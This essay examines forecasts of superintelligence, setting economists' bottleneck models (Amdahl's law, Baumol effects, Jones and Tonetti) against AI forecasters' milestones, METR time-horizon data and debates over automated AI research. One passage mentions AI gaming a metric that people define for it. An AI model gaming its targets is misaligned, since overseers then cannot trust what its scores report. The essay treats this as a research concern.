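# How tasks that still need people could delay superintelligence

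## What is being forecast, and how tasks that need people limit speed

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. AI already does part of the work of improving AI and will probably do more of it. Much of the spread in the forecasts comes from disagreement about how much the tasks that still need people will slow the rest.

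Growth economists tend to think that tasks that still need people will delay explosive growth for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate an American economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and any explosion comes later. Even if the whole economy automates at the pace of the computer industry, incomes do not explode until about 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from an earlier version of the paper: 4% more output by 2040, and an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

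At the other end, forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI that can take over AI research from people to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

The economists predict when national income will change, while the forecasters predict when AI will gain an ability. Part of the gap exists because AI could outdo every expert some years before it showed up in growth statistics. The rest is a real disagreement, because Jones and Tonetti also automate the production of ideas in their model, and the tasks left to people still slow it down.

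### The milestones on the way

Forecasts are sensitive to small differences in wording. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Planned Obsolescence*, points out that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones in some detail.

The first is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) places it at the point where the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher must also have research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and interpreting the results. Roughly, a company at that point would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

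Top-Expert-Dominating AI extends this beyond AI research to virtually all cognitive tasks. The test in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of these jobs at once, since there might not be enough computing power. Superintelligence, in the same scheme, is more capable still, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional. That is a high bar, but some people picture far more capable systems. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, complained that discussions of superintelligence focused on systems that are to humans as humans are to mice, and neglected the years in which AI would be only modestly ahead.

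The two research milestones compare AI without people to people without AI, so they don't specify how much people would still add to AI's work. Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess. The Automated Coder is a parity milestone for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a somewhat stricter one for research, since the human team in the comparison is the best in the world. At parity, people are probably still better at many important subtasks, and a company that dismissed them would get less done. Cotra's threshold for "full automation" of AI research allows for some of this loss, since it is met when firing all technical staff would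 slow progress by less than 25%.

### The wait before automated research, and the wait after it

Forecasters usually divide progress toward superintelligence into two stages, split at about the point where AI can do AI research unaided, because different factors limit the speed of each. In the first stage, human researchers do whatever AI cannot, so their number and speed matter. In the second, AI does the research, and each improvement makes it better at producing the next. The computing power available for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas then limit progress. The AI Futures Project's simulations of the second stage range from a takeoff lasting a few months to an acceleration that fades, with more hardware needed to reach superintelligence.

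The arithmetic is easiest to see in AI 2027, a scenario that the same group published in April 2025 and has since revised. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, sets out its steps. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters first estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it with no help from AI and no extra computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed the work up:

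| Gap | People alone | AI speedup at the start | Time at that speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5× | 8 months |
| To an AI researcher vastly better than the best human | 19 years | 25× | 9 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250× | 5 months |

The last column divides the time the work would take humans by the speedup in the third column. The scenario's own durations were shorter because the speedup keeps rising within each gap. The division reduces well over a century of human work to under two years. That result depends on the speedups, so anything that might cap them is of interest.

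### Amdahl's law

AI research, like most work, is a set of tasks, including proposing experiments, writing code, waiting for it to run, interpreting results, cleaning data, building evaluations and supervising training runs. Let *a*, the automated share, be the fraction of this work that AI can do, weighted by the human time each task takes. The remainder, 1 − *a*, consists of human-required tasks, which AI cannot yet do acceptably or which people have chosen to keep for themselves.

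In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl observed that speeding up part of a computation can never save more time than that part took. If the automated part runs *s* times faster, the whole runs faster by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

If a project takes people 100 hours and AI works ten times as fast as they do, automating half the work cuts the project to 55 hours, a speedup of 1.8. Automating 90% cuts it to 19 hours, a speedup of 5.3, and automating 99% cuts it to just under 11 hours, a speedup of 9.2. If the AI were infinitely fast, only the 50 hours, 10 hours or one hour of human work would remain, and the speedups would be 2, 10 and 100. The last few percent of automation therefore matter much more when AI is very fast. Going from 90% to 99% less than doubles the speedup with the slower AI but raises it tenfold with the infinitely fast one.

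*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a person working with an AI agent. The fraction of decisions that are new to the agent, and so need human judgement, is the part that will not shrink.

Newman used Amdahl's law to challenge AI 2027. Read strictly, the law implies that people's share of the original work must fall below 4% for an overall speedup of 25, below 0.4% for a speedup of 250, and below 0.05% for the speedup of 2,000 that the scenario assigned to superintelligence. Newman argued that such speedups are possible only if practically every detail of the research process can accelerate, including the awkward ones.

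In the discussion under the essay, the forecasters replied that their milestones already include the tasks that are hard to automate. They defined a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do everything that researchers and engineers at an AI company now do to improve the company's AI. Newman accepted that the objection had rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones. If AI alone can match a team of the best researchers, it must be able to complete every indispensable step somehow, so no task that requires people remains to limit speed under Amdahl's law, unless people decide to keep one. But the hard tasks must be automated before the milestone is reached, so the dispute is then about how long that takes and how fast progress can go in the meantime.

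### How well abundance in one task makes up for scarcity in another

Under Amdahl's law, every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each task. In real work, more of one task can to some extent make up for less of another. Economists measure how easily inputs can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

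Left and right shoes have an elasticity of substitution of zero, since a thousand extra left shoes are no use to someone who is short of right ones, while two brands of petrol have a very high one. Most pairs fall somewhere between. If cooking in a restaurant became free and unlimited, the owner would still need waiters, but could prepare dishes that need less attention at the table, so each waiter would serve more people. Similarly, a research team with unlimited free coding could test an idea five ways before a person has to judge it, so each judgement would count for more.

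When σ is below one, the scarce input eventually limits output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people must still decide which matrix to invert. Economists call a task like choosing the matrix a weak link. Total output stays finite even if output on every other task is infinite.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how high that finite limit is for AI research. Suppose AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited, and every researcher moves over to the tasks that remain. Those tasks are a fraction 1 − *a* of the work, so each of them now gets 1/(1 − *a*) times as much human effort as before. The surplus on the automated side then stretches that effort further, by a factor of (1 − *a*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). Multiply the two, and the ceiling on research output, as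 a multiple of what the same people would produce without AI, is

ceiling = (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ = 0, the stretching factor is one and the ceiling is 1/(1 − *a*), which is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI. Jones and Tonetti get the same exponent for a whole economy.

| Automated share | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
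| 0.9 | 10 | 27 | 100 | 366 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, and Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61. Two people who agree that AI can do 90% of research work can therefore put the limit at 27 times the human level, using 0.3, or at 366 times, using 0.61. If they agree on 99%, but one uses Amdahl's law and the other takes σ to be 0.5, their limits differ by a factor of 100.

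Nobody really knows the value of σ. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from a model by the research group Epoch AI, and allows a range of 0 to 0.83. Values in this literature rely on studies of how capital substitutes for labour across whole economies, which may be a poor guide to how coding substitutes for experimental judgement in a laboratory.

Actual output could also fall well short of the limits in the table. First, AI labour is finite. At σ = 0.5 and a 90% automated share, Tadepalli's equations put output at about 11 times the human level when the available AI labour equals ten times the human staff, and at 55 times when it equals a hundred times the staff, both below the ceiling of 100. Second, people may not be able to move to the remaining tasks. A software engineer whose job AI has taken over may not be good at choosing experiments. If the freed workers add nothing to the remaining tasks, only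 the stretching factor is left, and the ceiling in the same example drops from 100 to 10. At σ = 0 it drops to one, which means no gain.

### Finding out what share needs people

The automated share is just as hard to measure. One approach is to look at how researchers spend their time and count the tasks they still do themselves. *AI's most important number has never been measured* (2026) argues that all published estimates of the human share of knowledge work come from studies of this kind, and that none measures the minimum human share the work requires. Some of the work people do today is beyond AI, but they also do work that AI could do acceptably, because a company wants a human signature on it or has not yet changed its habits.

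The distinction matters for a forecast because, under Amdahl's law, small differences in the share of work that needs people can greatly change the maximum speedup. If people spend 20% of the original hours on a project but only 2% truly needs them, the project can run at most 5 times as fast under present practice, and at most 50 times as fast if people do only the work that needs them. Better models remove the first kind of human-required task, but the second kind remains until someone decides to drop it, which could happen at any time or never.

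Another approach starts from what AI can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times people on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. A time horizon of eight hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, however long the model itself runs. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks. On the new set, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, and every 131 days over 2023–2025.

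Tadepalli uses this trend to estimate the share of research work that AI can automate. If AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, the spread of task lengths determines how much work each doubling of the horizon automates. Tadepalli's central estimate is 60% of the work still left to people. Across the range of spreads Tadepalli allows, the figure varies from about 30% to 73%.

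The weak point is the assumption that a task's difficulty depends on its length. A good researcher may need only twenty minutes to decide which of two experiments should get the computing budget, yet AI could remain poor at such decisions long after it masters month-long programming jobs. METR's tasks are also mostly software and research problems with clear results to score, and AI tends to do best on problems of this kind. Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would, so they have added other methods.

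### Faster researchers and faster progress

Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve overall, compared with some earlier period. The pace of progress normally rises much less than labour uplift, because progress also depends on computing power, which researchers do not increase by working faster. Reports that AI has made researchers "three times more productive" can mean several things, but they do not mean that AI now improves three times as fast.

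Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) roughly estimates the difference. It models the speed of algorithmic research as labour uplift to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. A labour uplift of 4 with unchanged computing power then makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast. Algorithms account for perhaps two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs, which do not speed up, account for the other third. Overall progress therefore rises to 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times its earlier rate. Doubling that rate would require a labour uplift of about 5.3.

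The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would turn a labour uplift of 4 into a pace of about 2.1 or 1.3, respectively. Unlike the formulas above, this one has no ceiling, and Redwood Research trusts it only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

Labour uplift can mean several things. Making staff four times as fast is worth more than having four times as many, because a larger staff has to coordinate and cannot shorten a chain of steps that must happen in order. An AI that does 90% of the work, measured in lines of code for instance, may be worth far less than making everyone ten times as fast. In a May survey of AI users, METR (2026) also tried to separate speed from value, meaning what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. People with a fast assistant take on tasks they would never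 have bothered with before, and those tasks inflate the speed figure more than the value figure.

The newest short forecasts rely on a number from Lifland and colleagues, who infer that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level by November 2026. They stress that this is much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Redwood Research's formula, that pace would require a labour uplift of about 3.7.

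## The economists' case that hard-to-automate tasks keep growth slow

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those whose productivity hardly rises take up more of it. Machines have made farm workers many times as productive as they were a century ago, so food is cheap and farming is now a tiny part of national income. Nurses can't look after many times more patients than they did then, so nursing has become relatively expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As the fast-improving industries become a smaller part of the economy, overall growth comes to depend on the slow ones.

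*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this idea to AI. It models the economy as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one. In one simulation, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Eventually they do nearly everything, yet growth levels off at a steady rate and people still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks that only people can do have become so valuable. That could explain why income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year through 150 years of automation.

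For growth to explode in this model, machines must be able to do everything. Suppose they can do all the work of producing new ideas. More output then pays for more machines, the machines produce more ideas, and the ideas raise output again, with no human step to slow the loop. The equations give infinite income at a finite date, which in practice would mean growth far faster than any on record. If people must still do some of the tasks, however few, scarce human labour holds the loop back. (When the elasticity is exactly one, growth can explode once machines do a large enough share.)

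Even full automation might not make growth fast. If good ideas get harder to find, AI will have to search harder too. Aghion and colleagues point out that AI may improve the search without adding to the ideas there are to find. Some essential things may also be impossible to improve much. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants, which are limited by the laws of thermodynamics, improved only modestly.

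### Jones and Tonetti's history of automation

Jones and Tonetti quantify the argument. They treat the list of tasks as fixed, because tasks persist even as tools change. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, whether by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. For each task, a firm uses people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so they become the cheaper option for one task after another. Switching to machines brings no immediate gain, because at that point both cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as productivity at the task grows at the machines' faster rate.

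To estimate that speed, they needed to know what share of tasks machines had done in each decade since 1950. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

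Jones and Tonetti then split up the growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. It averaged 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Machines and other capital earned 35% of income over the period, so the sum is roughly

1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

The −0.1 covers people getting better at their tasks, plus everything else that might have changed productivity. The 3.6 means that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March 2026 version of the paper, this gap is at least 3 points in every industry studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, because the tasks people still did would have held output back.

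These figures are less certain than they look. The gap was 5 points a month before that version appeared, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. More seriously, much of the accounting depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast firms automated in the past. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT estimated, the gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

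They have better evidence that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Computing power has become far more abundant since 2000, yet the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

### What unlimited software would add

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Suppose machines suddenly did all of that work infinitely well, and the people they replaced did nothing else. Only the stretching factor from the earlier ceiling is then left. If *s* is the share of GDP that pays for the tasks in question, output rises by a factor of

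(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, unlimited software makes the country about 2% richer. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the gain is under 1%. With the same σ, they find that making all cognitive work unlimited raises output by only about 19%, even though they assume such work earns a third of GDP. The journal version of Charles Jones's "A.I. and Our Economic Future", which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises, also gives the 19% figure. The result is sensitive to σ, however, and at 0.75 unlimited cognitive work more than triples output.

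The gain also depends on what the replaced workers do next. If cognitive workers made up half the workforce, and all of them moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same equations would give a gain of nearly 50%. The calculation also leaves out any inventions that unlimited thinking might produce, and most AI optimists expect the large gains to come from those.

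### Two simulated futures

The simulations include inventions. Simulated research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation and research speed each other up.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. They simulate three versions of this future, in which machines can eventually do every task, people must always do 3% of tasks, or the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for 75 years.

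In the faster future, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing. Charles Jones calls this "Moore's Law everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It explodes around 2060, or never if people must keep some essential tasks. Jones's slides from May 2026 show a newer run in which growth reaches 13%, and the blogger Bayesian Investor says this happens by 2040. The faster future starts with the economy already growing at 4.2% a year, about twice the real rate, so it is best read as a test of how long the slow tasks can delay an explosion under generous assumptions.

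Whether growth explodes when the human share shrinks toward zero depends on how strongly each round of automation feeds the next. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number they call Φ (phi), and growth explodes if it is above one. Roughly,

Φ = (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

where the automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At the historical rate of 1.7%, Φ is just under one. At the computer industry's rate of about 4%, it is about two. The dividing line is at 1.75%, so the history that they extrapolate lies almost exactly on the edge of an explosion. This matters less for the dates than one might expect. Close to the line, the acceleration takes many decades, and even when Φ is two, machines need about 40 years to take over enough of the slow tasks.

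### One research field at a time

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research directly. Its model can describe a single field, such as cancer drugs or software, which makes it more useful for thinking about AI research than a model of the whole economy. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at those tasks compared with people for the same money, and how strongly the tasks it can't do hold back overall progress.

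Jones bases his estimate of how strong bottlenecks are on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, and the median field had the equivalent of σ = 0.5. The study compared teams made up of different people, so it provides little direct evidence about what happens when machines improve. Jones adds that computers can do matrix calculations in a minute that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced millions of times faster.

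Jones's upper limit has the same form as the earlier ceiling, but uses shares of the research budget instead of shares of tasks. If *r* is the share of the original budget that paid for tasks AI has not made practically free, and the laboratory moves the savings to those tasks, then at σ = 0.5

maximum speedup = 1 / *r*²

Jones assumes that people account for two thirds of research spending, and machines, buildings and materials for the rest.

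| What becomes infinitely productive | *r* | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the work that machines already do | 0.83 | 1.44× |
| All of the work that machines already do | 0.67 | 2.25× |
| All existing machine work, plus 25% of human tasks | 0.50 | 4× |
| All existing machine work, plus 90% of human tasks | 0.07 | 225× |
| 90% of human tasks, with existing machines no better | 0.40 | 6.25× |

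The last row applies the formula to a case that Jones mentions but doesn't calculate. The speedup of 225 is possible only if microscopes, particle accelerators and everything else in the laboratory also become infinitely productive. If they stay as they are, the same automation of human work gives a speedup of about six. All of these limits also depend on the laboratory being able to hire as many extra people as it wants at the going wage, which is doubtful for top researchers.

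Jones suggests using AI benchmarks to estimate the numbers for particular fields, with machine-learning research as an example. In a test called PaperBench, AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, which the test's designers split into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system in early 2025 could do 21% of them. If those tasks were typical of the whole field, and AI did them infinitely well, progress could speed up by at most 3.6 times with unlimited computing power for experiments, and by at most 1.35 times with no change in computing power. AI has become much better at this kind of work since then, so the 21% only illustrates the calculation. At 90%, the limits would be 225 times with unlimited computing power and 6.25 times with no change.

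The share of research tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. In Jones's model, AI has to take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold speedup is possible, however capable it is. Once it can do 80% of them, machines ten times as productive as today's are enough for that speedup. Jones also describes a "double bottleneck". Even if AI transforms some fields of research, the economy still depends on the others, so national growth rises by less than progress in the fastest-moving fields.

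### Whether slow growth means late superintelligence

Aghion and colleagues show how superintelligence could arrive while growth stays slow. In one of their cases, AI improves itself until its ability at cognitive tasks explodes, but output rises only modestly because physical work remains essential. Output also explodes only if the superintelligence can quickly find better ways to do physical work. Charles Jones similarly argues that a country needs to automate nearly all of its weak links to get very rich, but that an AI superhuman at software engineering alone could be dangerous, because it could help someone hack the financial system.

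Slow growth implies late superintelligence only if AI research contains essential tasks that machines will be slow to learn, and doing much more of the other work in the laboratory does little to make up for them. It also requires that AI companies can't automate their own research much faster than everyone else automates theirs. Jones and Tonetti build this last assumption into their model by giving research the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. An AI company in their simulations therefore has to wait for machines that can run a kindergarten or rewire an old building. That is a reasonable simplification for studying 70 years of American growth, but it doesn't fit a laboratory where most of the work happens on computers.

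Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves anything else. Coey expects companies to aim their research at whatever is holding them back, whereas new ideas in the model improve all machines. The economists can partly answer this, because firms have always had a reason to automate expensive bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tended to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, so the historical pace of automation already reflects that incentive. Companies may respond to it more effectively, though, with a technology they can apply to almost any task.

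Coey would also add "digital workers" to the model, a kind of labour that companies can expand through investment. But a digital worker is a machine that can do many tasks, and the model already has machines. Adding digital workers speeds up growth only if AI is general enough to do the tasks that hold everything else back.

Bayesian Investor thinks the economists go wrong here. Past machines each did one thing, so people had to automate tasks one at a time, and the last ones took a very long time. In this view, AI began about a decade ago to learn in a way that carries over between tasks, but the industry data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The remaining bottlenecks would mostly be things like energy, and σ between human and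 machine tasks would no longer matter.

This reply is weakest on robots. Bayesian Investor relies on the trend in METR's time horizons and asserts without argument that it extends to physical work. A forecast of 30% growth depends on that assumption, because people or machines have to build the houses and care for the sick, but a forecast of superintelligence depends on it much less. The objection to extrapolating from past automation is therefore stronger for AI research than for GDP.

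The economists can reply that people have made similar claims before. Electricity, engines and computers were all general-purpose technologies, and several of them automated parts of research, yet growth stayed at 2%. Charles Jones suggests that they may only have kept it from falling. He also notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they did well in a 2005 desert race. But these are mostly examples of slow adoption. According to the blog Future Economist, Jones agreed in a lecture at Berkeley that technologists had been right about how AI would develop over the past few years, but thought they might be overlooking obstacles to its wide use. An AI company using AI in its own research faces fewer of those obstacles than a hospital or a building firm.

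Benjamin Jones accepts that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is cognitive, such as pure mathematics or software design. Jones expects a modest effect in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work. AI research involves both kinds of work, since researchers write software but must also run large experiments to test it. The economists give good reasons to expect a long delay if even a modest share of AI research still needs people, but their data come from other industries and can't show how large that share will be.

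## The case that human judgement will remain necessary in research

Other critics look at how research and engineering teams work, and at what people in those teams would still do if AI took over most of their tasks. Some think part of the work will always need people, so people will always limit the speed of research. Others think AI will learn the hardest parts late, which would delay superintelligence but might not slow progress much after that. A few doubt that even fully automated research would lead to superintelligence quickly.

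### The work between tasks

In September 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are different, and that none guarantees the next. He was responding to some readers who took a chart in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to mean that an intelligence explosion was near. The chart tracks how much of the company's research its AI does.

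A researcher who has AI write the code for an experiment and then checks it has delegated a task. If the code no longer needs checking, AI has automated the task. To automate the whole research process, AI would also have to decide which experiment to run and how to interpret the result. Even then, progress might not speed up, for example because experiments have to wait for computing power. If it did, the gain might happen only once, whereas in an intelligence explosion each improvement makes the next one come faster.

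"Recursive self-improvement" is the vaguest of these terms. METR (2026) avoids it as a technical term because people use it differently. Some use it whenever better AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people.

Narayanan expects AI to take over every task that people understand well enough to specify. People would keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. In an AI laboratory this might mean noticing that two teams' results conflict, or that a benchmark has stopped measuring anything useful. Narayanan and colleagues have found that AI agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but Narayanan doesn't base the argument on those findings because AI may soon overcome these weaknesses.

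The main evidence comes from software engineering. Many companies and teams have more or less reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code. They still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much better off users are. Problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout are still coming to light. In 2025 many people had expected that at this point software output would increase enormously, companies would build their own programs instead of buying them, and engineers would become obsolete. Narayanan concedes that AI research could turn out differently, but thinks the default expectation should be that it follows the same pattern as software.

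The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) uses a different precedent, mathematics, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because AI can check its results and practise thousands of times. A reader, Cindy Wu, made a point close to Narayanan's, replying that most of the work is defining a good metric, since somebody has to turn a vague aim into a target that AI can pursue without gaming it. Patel (2026) answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers already have metrics for general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

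People still have to notice when a higher score no longer indicates a better model. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes a long-standing gap between models that score as more accurate and models that users find more productive. The best researchers make many ideas work together and improve many metrics at once, which Lambert considers a very different skill from improving a single metric.

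The events of late 2026 don't refute Narayanan's prediction, but that is partly because it is hard to test. If AI takes over a task, people can always conclude that the task was specifiable after all. The Millennium Prize problem fits the prediction well, since mathematicians had already stated exactly what a solution had to prove. If AI carried out a research process well from start to finish, with nobody working between the tasks, that would be evidence against the prediction.

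### Activities that AI learns late

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman assumes that AI will learn some research activities much later than others, but not that any task is beyond it. The range of activities is also growing. Improving a model at legal analysis or business planning may require training data and tests designed for that field, probably with help from its experts. Where nobody can reliably judge answers, a laboratory may struggle to improve its models quickly, no matter how much of the other work AI does.

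Patel has some evidence that field experts matter less than this suggests. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han compared the data and the model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026 for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated better synthetic text, which they can do without expertise in any other field. But the study used public datasets and covered only pretraining. For later stages of training, leading companies also buy practice tasks from specialist suppliers. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) reports that some of these suppliers have passed $1 billion in revenue, even though much of what they sell is poor.

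The AI 2027 forecasters argued that strength in one activity can make up for weakness in another. For example, even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Newman doubts that this works for every activity, and adds that AI will probably learn to carry out experiments long before it learns to choose them well.

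One commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could even favour short timelines, because AI might be far better than people at whatever slows people down most. For example, 200 activities might run side by side, with 199 taking people a year each and one taking 100 years. An AI that was half as fast as people at some of the short activities, but a hundred times as fast at the long one, would finish everything in two years. Newman replied that human research doesn't depend on a single long activity like this, and asked what that activity would be.

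Newman's own example also has 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is much better than people at 190 of them but gives no real help with the other ten, those ten are still at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. Another commenter pointed out that AI also works faster than people. If it were only as good as people at the last ten activities but worked 30 times as fast, the limit would rise to 3,000 times. Newman answered that speed is little use without competence, since even many fast AIs may be worth little if they all choose experiments badly.

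Both have a point, and who is right depends on how well AI does the research tasks it is worst at. If it can match people at those tasks, its speed removes most of the bottleneck, but if it is clearly worse, people have to keep doing them at human speed.

Newman suggested that the AI 2027 forecast would look too optimistic if AI sped up only a fixed set of tasks, or if people had to keep supervising it as closely as before. The need for supervision fell quickly in 2026. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% five months earlier. This seriously weakens the claim that the hard activities will need people for long, although the other 74% may well include the hardest ones.

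In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) compares the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from METR's benchmark with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, both at an 80% success rate. For the best AI at the start of September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work. That puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes. Yet GovAI notes that OpenAI has reported AI routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days. Both can be true if AI often succeeds at long tasks but fails at more than a fifth of fairly short ones. In that case, AI would save a lot of time, but someone would still have to check its work.

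Newman's last argument was Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. One of the forecasters replied that this kind of caution would have misled them in the past. Three years earlier, their median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had been around 2060. By 2025 they had moved it to about 2031, partly because AI had done better than they expected on benchmarks and in practical use.

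### Whether automated research would be enough

Narayanan also questions whether more research means more progress. Individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, which Narayanan calls the production-progress paradox. People can see productivity rise immediately but can judge progress only in retrospect, so they optimise for productivity instead. AI may make this worse, because researchers who all use similar models develop similar ideas. Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether AI companies will suffer from this.

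Progress has sped up at one AI company, at least. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the paradox. It fits a weaker version better, because output seems to have grown much more than the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. But computing power may explain most of that difference. By Redwood Research's formula, even if staff really worked eight times as fast, progress would be only about 2.4 times as fast without more computing power for experiments.

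There is also some doubt about what METR measured. Smith (2026) points out in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the estimate relies on Anthropic's own index of AI capability and on data the company has not published. If the index misses something important, it could keep rising while the progress that matters slows down, which is the kind of mistake Narayanan warns about.

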